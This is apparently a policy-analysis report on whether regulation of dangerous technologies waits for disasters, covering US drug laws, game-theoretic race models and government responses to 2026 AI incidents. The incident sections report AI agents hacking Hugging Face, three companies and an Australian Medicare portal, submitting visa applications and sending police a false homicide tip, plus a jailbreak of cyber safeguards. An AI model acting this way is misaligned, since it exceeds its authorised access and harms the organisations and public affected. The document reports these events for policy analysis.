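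Few people without ties to developers know how frontier models work, so hiring only from that group would not solve the problem. A legal right to test models would make the institute less dependent on developers' goodwill. A company could still complain about a critical report, but it could not respond by withholding its next model.

The institute's success may also have made a law seem less urgent. By Alesina and Drazen's reasoning, it makes delay easier to bear. Narayan cited the institute's access to models when he defended voluntary testing. Without it, ministers would have found it harder to tell the public that they could manage without a bill.

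## Does regulation of dangerous technologies usually wait for a disaster?

Some of the best-known safety laws followed disasters. But governments have also regulated dangerous technologies before anything went wrong, and many disasters have led to no law. American drug law is the usual example of regulation after a disaster. In 1938 and again in 1962, a dangerous drug helped rescue a bill already before Congress.

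### Theories of sudden change

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the US government suddenly takes up subjects it has neglected for years. Drawing on 247 interviews, mostly with people who worked on health and transport, he found that problems, solutions and politics tend to develop separately. Specialists may work on a proposal for years before anyone in power wants it. An opportunity for change, or "policy window", opens when a problem becomes urgent or the political mood changes. Someone then has to present a finished proposal as a solution to the problem before attention moves on. A disaster can open a window, but so can an election or the expiry of an old law.

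In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to change what Congress discussed, partly because seismologists and engineers were already organised and had proposals to promote.

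In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tried to explain why policy stays the same for decades and then changes quickly. They argued that a small group of officials, companies and experts can control policy on a subject for as long as the public thinks well of that subject. Critics break that control by changing the subject's image, or by taking their case to a court, committee or state government that the group does not dominate.

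American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, and criticism of the industry had been growing for about a decade. This history complicates the claim that disasters cause policy change, even though civilian nuclear power is one of the main examples given for it.

### How a shock could move a veto player

A disaster makes delay more damaging to any party that voters might blame. In the earlier two-party war of attrition, where agreement took five months on average, the two sides have a 45% chance of agreeing within any three months. If a disaster doubles the monthly damage from delay for three months, the chance rises to 70%. In the remaining 30% of cases, the damage then returns to its earlier level, and the two sides are as slow to agree as before.

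Public attention also weakens companies that rely on what Culpepper called quiet politics. Campaigners who have spent years trying to interest voters in a safety rule may suddenly succeed. Experts and lobbyists who said the existing rules were adequate lose credibility, so legislators look for advice elsewhere.

After a disaster, a party that dislikes regulation may accept a law it would have refused a month earlier. But it will look for the mildest law that ends the criticism, so the disaster may do more to get a law passed than to make it strict.

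### The elixir deaths and the 1938 act

In September 1937 the Massengill company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and that the law did not require toxicity tests. The medicine killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

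The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons. It could seize the drug only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. If the label had said "solution", the FDA would have had no legal grounds to act.

President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in June 1938, eight months after the deaths became known. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), a medical history, describes the act as a reaction to the deaths, and FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018) says that a drug crisis "pushed the bill into law".

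*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007), a study of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, begins by noting how often scholars say that tragedies lead to regulation. The "tragedies" they cite range from the gas leak at Bhopal in India to Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, which exposed conditions in the meat industry. The category is so broad that a historian could find a tragedy behind almost any law.

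The timing of the 1938 act suggests that the deaths mattered less than they do in the usual story. Cavers, who helped draft the first version of the bill in 1933 and admitted he was biased, described its progress in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, five months after it became law. In his view, there was seldom any doubt during those five years that Congress would pass some law. The industries mostly accepted this and tried to get a law narrow enough not to disturb their business but respectable enough to satisfy the public.

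Both chambers had passed versions of the bill by June 1936, but it failed that month because they could not agree on whether the FDA or the Federal Trade Commission should police advertising. The Senate passed a new version in March 1937, six months before the elixir went on sale. The House did not act on it that year, even in a special session held soon after the deaths.

Early in 1938 Congress settled the dispute over who would regulate advertising by passing a separate bill that gave the job to the Federal Trade Commission. That dispute had blocked the food and drug bill in 1936, so settling it could explain the timing of the 1938 act about as well as the deaths can.

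Cavers also saw little sign of public pressure. The New York Times seems to have put the bill on its front page only once, in 1935, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after the act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. Cavers blamed newspapers that feared losing advertising. Organised groups made up for some of this. FDLI credits women's organisations, and *Part II*, the FDA's own history, credits journalists and consumer groups with helping to push a reluctant Congress to sponsor a bill in the first place.

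The deaths more clearly affected the law's content. The drafters of 1933 had kept the FDA's role as policing violations after they occurred, and Cavers thought a licensing system would have been politically impossible. After the deaths, members of Congress introduced bills to control new drugs. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* says that an official report presented the deaths as avoidable and that Congress redrafted the stalled bill on that basis. The final act required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Without the elixir, Congress would probably have passed a food and drug law at about the same time, but one that lacked this requirement.

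Other drugs had killed people without having this effect. Ballentine quotes the FDA's head, Walter Campbell, pointing out in 1937 that dinitrophenol was still causing deaths and blindness years after it came on the market. The elixir disaster fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event much better because it killed about a hundred people within weeks and had one obvious cause, whereas dinitrophenol harmed people gradually.

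### Thalidomide and Kefauver's bill

The next major drug law began as an attempt to make medicines cheaper. Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, opened hearings on drug prices in 1959. In April 1961 he introduced a bill that would have limited drug patents and required companies to prove that their products worked. In June 1962 the Senate Judiciary Committee removed or weakened much of the bill.

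In July 1962, the Washington Post reported that an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had kept thalidomide off the American market by insisting on better evidence of its safety. The sedative had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly in Europe. The Senate passed a strengthened drug bill 78 to 0 in August, and President Kennedy signed the law in October.

**What two drug disasters did for bills already in Congress**

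| | 1938 act | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First bill | June 1933 | April 1961 |
| Position before the shock | Passed by the Senate, waiting in the House | Weakened in a Senate committee |
| Harm | 105 deaths in the United States | Thousands of birth defects, mostly abroad |
| Time from news to law | Eight months | Three months |
| Main new duty on drug makers | Show that a drug is safe before selling it | Show that it works |
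| What the sponsors did not get | FDA control of advertising | Limits on drug patents |

The United States had largely escaped the thalidomide disaster, so a near miss and harm in other countries were enough to get Congress to act. The new law did not fit the danger especially well, because thalidomide worked as a sedative and a rule that companies must prove effectiveness would not have kept it off the market. Kefauver's supporters attached the proposal they had ready to the problem everyone was discussing, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Congress did not restore the patent limits, which had nothing to do with birth defects.

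### Crises and the institutions already in place

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, that rapid progress on international AI rules may become possible only after a crisis. They write that crises "compress decision timelines, weaken vetoes and elevate coordination as a solution". In a crisis, authority passes temporarily to a few officials or experts, who can bypass people who would normally block a decision.

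The paper compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, which gave governments a common interest. Central banks and finance ministries already had the powers and expertise to respond. Lasting reforms followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on bank capital.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain's recently created National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical credibility to coordinate the response, and the government later centralised its handling of cyber crises. Little changed internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction.

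COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count but led to the least change in international rules. Governments argued about where the virus came from and whom to blame, and the World Health Organization could not compel them to cooperate. This suggests that the amount of harm is a poor guide to the reform that follows. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises mostly speed up the use of existing institutions and rarely create new ones, so the quality of the response depends on the institutions already in place.

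That conclusion is plausible, and the American drug laws support it, since the FDA already existed and knew what powers it lacked. But the paper relies on desk research and interviews about three crises, chosen because the responses to them differed. Three cases are too few to show which of the paper's four conditions explain why the financial reforms succeeded. The paper is also mainly about coordination between governments, which is different from passing a bill.

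Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis shows that opponents of new laws can keep much of their power to block them after a disaster. On 29 September 2008, two weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, the House rejected a rescue for the banks. Share prices fell sharply, and the House approved a revised version four days later. The Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened financial regulation, took until July 2010 and passed the Senate with exactly the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster. By then the Democrats had won the presidency and larger majorities in Congress. The crisis may have helped them win, and that may have done more for the reform than any change of mind among its opponents.

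### Rules without disasters, and disasters without rules

In the early 1970s scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. A conference at Asilomar in California followed in 1975, and the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines in June 1976, before anyone had been hurt.

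The guidelines were a condition of federal research funding and did not bind private companies. Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none. In 1977, Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance that covered every laboratory in the city. The guidelines and the local law were therefore adopted without a disaster, though the absence of one may have made a national law harder to pass.

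Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 is stronger evidence that binding rules can come before a disaster. It created a public authority to license research on human embryos and made it a crime to grow one in a laboratory beyond 14 days. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978, and a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended a licensing authority in 1984. Many scientists supported regulation because the alternative might have been a ban on embryo research, which a large majority of MPs had backed in an early vote in 1985. Parliament still took six years after Warnock's report to pass the law.

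The EU, California and New York also adopted their rules for frontier developers before the AI incidents of 2026. The release of ChatGPT was an external shock for European politicians, but it was not a disaster.

Many disasters also fail to lead to new regulation. In 2017 hackers stole personal data on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Data security bills had been before Congress for years, the harm was widespread and the company was unpopular. Congress let people freeze their credit files for free but did not pass a general privacy law. One persistent obstacle was disagreement over whether a federal law should override state laws, which is also an obstacle to AI legislation.

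Even after a disaster that dominates the news, a proposal with majority support may fail under the Senate's rules. Four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in December 2012, a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers won 54 votes, six short of the 60 it needed.

### Counting the disasters that changed nothing

Studying only disasters that led to laws can't show whether regulation usually waits for a disaster. A fair test must also include disasters that changed nothing and bills that passed without one. For example, a researcher could follow 100 safety bills in a legislature for two years, whether or not a disaster occurs.

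**A hypothetical sample of 100 safety bills**

| | Passed | Did not pass | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster during the two years | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| No disaster | 8 | 72 | 10% |

In this example, a disaster triples a bill's chance of passing, but most bills still fail after one. Eight of the 14 laws that passed did so without a disaster. So disasters can make regulation much more likely even if most regulation passes without one.

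Even if disasters had no effect, we would expect two of the 20 bills in the top row to pass. A historian could still write a convincing account of how a disaster caused each of those two to pass.

A serious accident is more likely to precede a law by coincidence in industries where accidents are common. If serious accidents happen at random, on average once every two years, the chance of at least one in the 12 months before any given law is 39%. Weak rules can also both cause accidents and prompt reformers to write bills, so accidents and bills would appear together even if the accidents changed no votes.

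A researcher would therefore need to set a threshold of harm in advance, such as ten deaths, and use accident or medical records to list every event above it. Newspaper archives would be a worse source, because events that lead to laws get more coverage. The researcher would also need to record whether a bill was ready before each event, follow every event for the same length of time, and compare the bills with similar ones that did not follow a disaster. Birkland came closer to this than most by comparing whole classes of events, but he looked mainly at congressional attention, which often leads to hearings but no law.

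### Would a warning slow the developers themselves?

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a game-theoretic reason to doubt that a disaster would make developers more careful without a new law. In his model, two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do every kind of human mental work.

Suppose two sides are racing to deploy a system and the winner takes everything. Let *V* be the value of winning, *I* the cost of deploying and *p* the chance that the system is safe. If it is not safe, both sides lose *D*, whichever deployed it. The first to deploy expects *pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − *p*)*D*. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both, so going first is better than coming second whenever *pV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

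Suppose *V* = 30, *I* = 10, *p* = 0.8 and *D* = 100. The first to deploy expects to lose 6 and the other expects to lose 20, so each wants to be first. Suppose a smaller accident then convinces both that a catastrophe would be twice as bad, raising *D* to 200. The expected losses rise to 26 and 40, but going first is still better by 14. A player with no rival would deploy only if the prize were worth more than 37.5 before the accident, or 62.5 after it. A player with a rival would deploy for any prize worth more than 12.5, both before and after the accident.

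A warning can speed up the race if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's. If each thinks its own system is five percentage points more likely to be safe than the other's, doubling *D* lowers the value at which it will deploy from 6.25 to 0.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. If both sides held back, each would get 0, which is better than losing 6. Tan contrasts his model with one that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published through RAND in 2025, in which the players choose whether to race. In that model, both sides can keep holding back if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first, so a warning that raised the expected harm could help.

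Tan also assumes that a warning changes beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be. An accident seems at least as likely to change beliefs about how safe the systems are. If an accident lowered *p* from 0.8 to 0.4, then under Tan's formula the value needed to justify going first would double from 12.5 to 25. A player who valued the prize at 20 would then stop.

The winner of an AI race may not take everything either. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 role-playing games about such a race, in which several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. If coming second were worth a quarter of the prize, the threshold in Tan's model would again rise from 12.5 to 25. The paper also reports that the players' government policies were slow and usually reactive. Both findings are impressions from a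 game, and real governments may behave differently.

Tan accepts that a warning could slow the race if it led governments to change the payoffs. Suppose whoever deploys an unsafe system faces a penalty of 100 on top of the shared loss. The prize value above which a player prefers not to wait then rises from 12.5 to 37.5, so a player who values the prize at 30 now prefers to wait. A government could impose such a penalty on the companies under its control, but the rivals in Tan's model are countries, and a penalty in one would not deter the other.

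## What did the AI incidents of 2026 change?

By early December 2026, governments had responded to the year's AI incidents with warnings, voluntary agreements, investigations and bills. But Congress and the British and Australian parliaments had passed no laws that put new duties on frontier developers. The harshest action against a developer, the American export controls on Anthropic, came in June, a month before the public heard about the break-in at Hugging Face.

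### Mythos and the June order

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The discovery harmed nobody, but criminals or spies with a similar model could have used such flaws to break into computers around the world.

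President Trump signed his order on early access to frontier models on 2 June, 33 to 62 days later, depending on the starting date used in April. An early draft would have made government vetting mandatory. In May, Trump declined to sign a draft that gave the government 90 days with each model. The order he signed gave it up to 30 days, and only if the developer agreed. Mythos probably led the White House to take up the subject, but the order became weaker during drafting.

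The order's content fits the view that Mythos prompted it. Security agencies were to design a classified test to decide which models the order covered, and the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. By 27 July it had reportedly sent draft standards to the developers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

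### The export controls on Anthropic

On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes it. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the models, and it risked criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The rule applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company turned the models off for everyone. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the restriction the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

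The reason for the controls is less certain, because Lutnick's letter did not give one. Anthropic believed that officials had found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable 5 from doing certain cybersecurity tasks. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in reacting to concerns about the model. Both accounts could be true. But the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk before the Mythos announcement, and Anthropic had sued over the label. The controls may therefore reflect the government's relations with one company as much as its response to dangerous models.

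The department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, as Miller reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then members of Congress from both parties had asked what the legal basis was, and a legal technology firm had sued. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

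Export law let the government act quickly without going to Congress, but it was poorly suited to the problem. It restricts foreign access to technology, while a jailbreak is also dangerous when an American uses it.

### The break-ins and the White House Accord

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agents were responsible. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies, after a misunderstanding with a partner left a test connected to the internet. In September, OpenAI said that its models had also unexpectedly interacted with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, but had reached only public information (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

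The incident may have helped the proposals for AI oversight that surfaced around the same time, but it did not produce them. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill on testing frontier models on the day of OpenAI's announcement, but his staff are unlikely to have written it in a day. The AI Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act followed two days later, on 23 July, but the FRONTIER Act's safety rules came from the draft that Saxena dates to 4 June. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, before anyone outside OpenAI had publicly linked the break-in to an AI developer.

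The White House Accord came 70 days after OpenAI's announcement. In *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) quote Trump as telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." The agreement is one page long. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that it leaves open whether to turn its commitments into law, saying only that this may make sense "over time".

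On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* names the other leaders as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's technology chief and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to MeriTalk, Kupor said on 12 October that the group was considering how the government could check developers' safety claims for itself. He also pointed to existing liability law and argued against slowing AI development.

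Soon after the new group formed, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. Claude had also sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. The group's leaders replied that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". Their statement created no legal duty, though UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* treats it as a requirement. TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* points out that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

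On 3 December, 65 days after the accord, officials and the six companies set dates for carrying it out. Besides hiring auditors, the companies agreed to form internal monitoring teams by the end of the month. They "will aim" to have a board committee at each company review compliance by 31 January, according to the White House statement that CNA quotes.

The FTC had more legal force. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, and on 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas for documents, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The agency relied on its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has not said whether it has found a violation. It opened the investigation in the summer, possibly before the break-in. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the week of the subpoenas,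 also under consumer protection laws, as Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

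After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed old training and test runs and found the breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed a government address meant for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the message for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

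Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that Sam Altman had declined to appear. The hearing came 109 days after the breach, 26 days after OpenAI's email and less than two weeks after Albanese's announcement, so how quickly parliament appears to have acted depends on the starting point.

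On 10 November, the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered because of the breach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One suggestion was to consider a new crime for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

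These proposals closely match the incident, especially the penalty for slow reporting. But Australia was already preparing AI laws for 2027 before it learned of the breach, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), and the laws are still due in 2027. The breach seems to have changed what the government plans to put in the laws, but not when it plans to pass them.

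OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would accept a legal duty to disclose breaches, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*. Kwon said OpenAI had been trying to work out its own standard and that society's representatives should make more of these decisions. Both companies were waiting for approval of large data centres in Australia, which gave them a reason to agree.

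### Burnham's turn in November

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people, detected an intrusion on 26 November. Two days later it confirmed that it had been deliberately attacked, according to The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). Payments continued, but the department took down many online services. It has since restored its main benefits platform and says it has no evidence of data loss (Department for Work and Pensions, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*).

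Four days after the attack came to light, Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. His planned G20 code on AI now had a name, the "Manchester Compact", and principles on human control, disclosure by developers, independent checks and protection against misuse. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he ordered a review of every department's cyber defences. The government will also amend its cyber-security bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the new rules should cover government services.

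This was a big change for Burnham. When he took office in July, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). On 9 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement, he told MPs that AI posed risks to national security but "could be the source of solutions to keeping us safer" (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*). The Hugging Face break-in had evidently not led him to express alarm in public.

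The attack on the benefits department is an odd argument for regulating frontier developers, though. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, but IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* says this is an assessment, not a forensic finding. The Associated Press reported on 30 November that the authorities did not know who was responsible. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the AI-assisted attacks it has seen since September mostly exploited old weaknesses, and that AI made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. The attackers could have used a freely available model that no frontier developer controlled.

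Burnham had other reasons to speak when he did. The AI Security Institute had written to him that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November. The attack, the letter and the calls came too close together for their timing to show which mattered most. His plans give a slight indication, since the reviews of government cyber defences fit the attack and the compact on human control fits the letter. None of the measures gives the institute a legal right to test a model.

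### How long each response took

The counts in the table start on the day the public or the government concerned learned of each event, because it makes little sense to count from the day of a breach that nobody knew about. For Mythos, the range covers all of April.

**Responses to the AI incidents of 2026**

| Type of response | What happened | Counted from | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Burnham's warning to MPs, 30 November | Detection of the attack on the benefits department | 4 |
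| Statement | Australia's plan for an AI regulator, 10 November | OpenAI's email to Services Australia | 61 |
| Statement | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face | 75 |
| Voluntary commitment | US order invites early access to models, 2 June | Mythos's discoveries | 33–62 |
| Voluntary commitment | White House Accord, 29 September | OpenAI's announcement | 70 |
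| Voluntary commitment | Dates for carrying out the accord, 3 December | OpenAI's announcement | 135 |
| Use of existing powers | EU requests for information, late August | OpenAI's announcement | 36–39 |
| Use of existing powers | US export controls on Anthropic, 12 June | Mythos's discoveries | 43–72 |
| Use of existing powers | FTC subpoenas, 14 October | OpenAI's announcement | 85 |
| Bill | Warner's testing bill, 21 July | OpenAI's announcement | 0 |
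| Bill | AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | OpenAI's announcement | 2 |
| Binding new law on developers | None from Congress or the British or Australian parliament by 3 December | OpenAI's announcement | At least 135 |

The dates only partly support the expectation that presidents and prime ministers would respond within weeks, that legislatures would produce only bills, and that binding action would come soonest where a law already existed.

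Executives responded at very different speeds. Burnham took four days to give a speech, while the White House took ten weeks to produce its accord. The difference probably has less to do with the two governments than with what they produced, since a prime minister can give a speech alone but the accord needed the signatures of six companies.

Legislators introduced bills faster than any executive acted, mainly because they already had drafts. In California, too, legislators had been considering bills on AI auditors since 2025. The state enacted laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring. Those laws came at least ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and are the closest thing to new binding rules after the summer's incidents.

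Every binding action against a developer in the table rested on an existing law. This is partly true by definition, because a government without a suitable power has to pass a law before it can act. Comparing governments that already had some power is more informative. The EU's AI Office had a law written for AI models and sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining the power to enforce it. The US government had to use laws on exports and consumer protection. Its export controls were much harsher than the EU's requests, but they lasted only 18 days. A law written for AI developers may therefore produce a steadier response, although one European and one American case are weak evidence.

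The amount of harm did not predict how strong the response was. Mythos's discoveries hurt nobody, yet the controls on its successors were the year's toughest measure. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, but it led to a detailed plan for a regulator. Altman called the Hugging Face break-in the most serious example of unexpected behaviour his company had seen, but the main American response was a voluntary accord.

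### Other possible causes

More capable models could explain both the incidents and the responses, because they are better at breaking into systems and also worry officials directly. The AI Security Institute once estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February the institute put the figure at under five months. In a year, the tasks would become about 2.8 times as long at the older rate and about 5.3 times as long with a doubling time of five months. Those estimates alone might have made an official want new rules, even if no agent had ever escaped from a test.

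Developers were also asking for rules. Before the break-ins became public, Dario Amodei of Anthropic responded to the June order by proposing mandatory third-party testing. In September he called on the industry to slow down, and within weeks Anthropic and five other companies had signed the accord. Because the signatories wanted something like it, the accord is weak evidence that the incidents forced the government to act. But the incidents prompted some of the developers' appeals. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had learned from its failure to report the breach promptly, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

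In the United States, the midterm elections on 3 November are a third possible explanation. Trump announced the accord 35 days before the vote, when most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The outline of the SAFE AI Act came 16 days after the vote but 121 days after OpenAI's announcement, so the election is the more obvious explanation for its timing. The election's effects may also last longer than those of any incident. Democrats won full control of six more states, according to Lau and colleagues, and every state with a full frontier law passed it under Democratic control. The elections can't explain what happened in Britain, where the next general election is more than two years away.

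The incidents also influenced voters' views on AI, but the public was already concerned. In a JWS Research survey in August, before Australians had heard about the Medicare breach, 44% of respondents saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

Incidents became public so often that a government announcement could easily have followed one by coincidence. News of them broke on 16, 21 and 30 July, in late September, in early October and on 27 November. The two weeks after each of those dates together cover about 40% of the days between 16 July and 3 December, so a government that picked an announcement date at random from that period would have had about a 40% chance of appearing to respond quickly to an incident.

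### Evidence that would count against the incidents

The claim that an incident caused a measure is much weaker if documents from before the incident contain the same measure. That is already the case for the FRONTIER Act's safety rules and Australia's decision to legislate. It may also be true of Burnham's cabinet committee, since the government has not said when it began planning one. The Australian government has published its review's recommendations but not the full report, which might show whether officials had wanted a regulator with these powers all along.

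Incidents that drew no government response would also count against the idea that incidents lead to oversight. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If governments responded to almost none of these, the few responses may have depended on something else, such as a government that already wanted to act. A researcher could compare Australia with countries where agents failed to get into government systems. If those countries announce similar regulators at about the same time, rising AI capability would explain Australia's regulator better than the Medicare breach does.

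The best evidence for the claim is that the breach had no political effect during the 83 days when Australia's government did not know about it. Once the prime minister learned of it, he complained to Altman and set up a task force, and less than two months later he announced plans for a regulator. AI models did not become much more capable in September, and Australian opinion was already wary, so the news itself must have mattered. The timing of the news depended on OpenAI, and Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if the company had not sent its email.

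## When is waiting the better choice, and how can a government prepare to act quickly?

Waiting makes sense when a rule would be costly and hard to undo, better evidence is likely soon, and serious harm is unlikely in the meantime. These conditions fit detailed safety tests and licences better than a duty to report incidents, since reports supply much of the evidence a government would be waiting for. Waiting is riskier for a divided or unstable government, because if it waits a year, it may be unable to act when the year is up.

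### The case for waiting

An early law may rely on a measure, such as training compute, that soon stops working. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025), estimates that AI algorithms become about 400% more efficient each year. If that means a fivefold gain, a developer could match a model that took 10^26 computing operations with 2 × 10^25 a year later and 4 × 10^24 the year after, which is below even the EU's threshold. In 2024 developers also began to make large gains from a later training stage that teaches models to reason through problems. Ball points out that many existing thresholds would have missed the resulting models, although they were plainly at the frontier.

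Better drafting can solve part of this problem. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could cover everything a company trains, including models it keeps in-house. It would still need a test for which companies are large enough to be covered, but companies change more slowly than training methods.

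Legislators may also target the wrong danger. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argues that the burst of lawmaking after ChatGPT came too early, before the most harmful capabilities had appeared. Campaigners who had warned that AI could help someone make a pathogen lost credibility when evidence suggested the risk was still limited. Rules against future dangers are also unpopular and easy to organise against because they impose burdens immediately but bring benefits later.

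Later events fit some of Leicht's argument better than the rest. The industry's super PACs, which formed in 2025, fit the warning that opponents would return better organised. But California passed SB 53 only a year after its first bill failed, and the biological risk soon looked less remote. Less than five months after Leicht's essay, OpenAI said that several tests showed its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, cites this statement.

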